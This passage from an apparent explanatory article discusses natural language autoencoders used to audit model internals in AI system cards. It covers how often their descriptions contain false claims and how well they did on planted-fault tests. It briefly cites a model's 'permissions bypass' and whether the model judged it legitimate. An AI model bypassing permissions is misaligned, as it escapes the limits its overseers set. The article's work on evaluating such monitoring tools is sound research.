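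The same audit produced a discovery that the researchers confirmed by looking at the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred the user was really a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

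Karvonen and colleagues doubt the tool was necessary. They described the behavior in this case and three others from the same paper to Claude Opus, without giving the cause, and Opus could guess the NLA's explanation each time. The explanations may still be right, but a system card should compare the tool's findings with what someone could learn by reading the conversation. Most case studies in system cards don't include that comparison.

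Individual claims in the descriptions also need checking, because NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the model's input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighboring tokens. Removing a false claim harmed the rebuilt activation only somewhat less than removing a true one, and the difference was noisy, so the rebuilding step did not expose errors as well as they had hoped.

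*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a possible reason. In one experiment, a description identified the right activation among 40 candidates 95.0% of the time, and a copy with one claim falsified did so 94.9% of the time. Training rewards a description for distinguishing one activation from others, which a mostly correct description can do even if it contains a false statement. More training doesn't reliably fix this. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that performance on all their tests improved early in training, but that prolonged training could worsen it on some auditing tasks. They did, however, reduce the number of false claims by extending the method.

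Researchers have therefore tested the tools in system cards against some known answers, mostly planted faults. The CHIVE test on natural behavior came out in August 2026, after both the Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 cards. Karvonen and colleagues still consider the tools valuable because they provide evidence about internal states that no other method can obtain. But they point out that a statement such as "the model viewed the permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would have refrained from the bypass had it not viewed it as legitimate. They recommend testing whether the model relied on that view by changing the prompt or the activations, where a clean experiment is possible.
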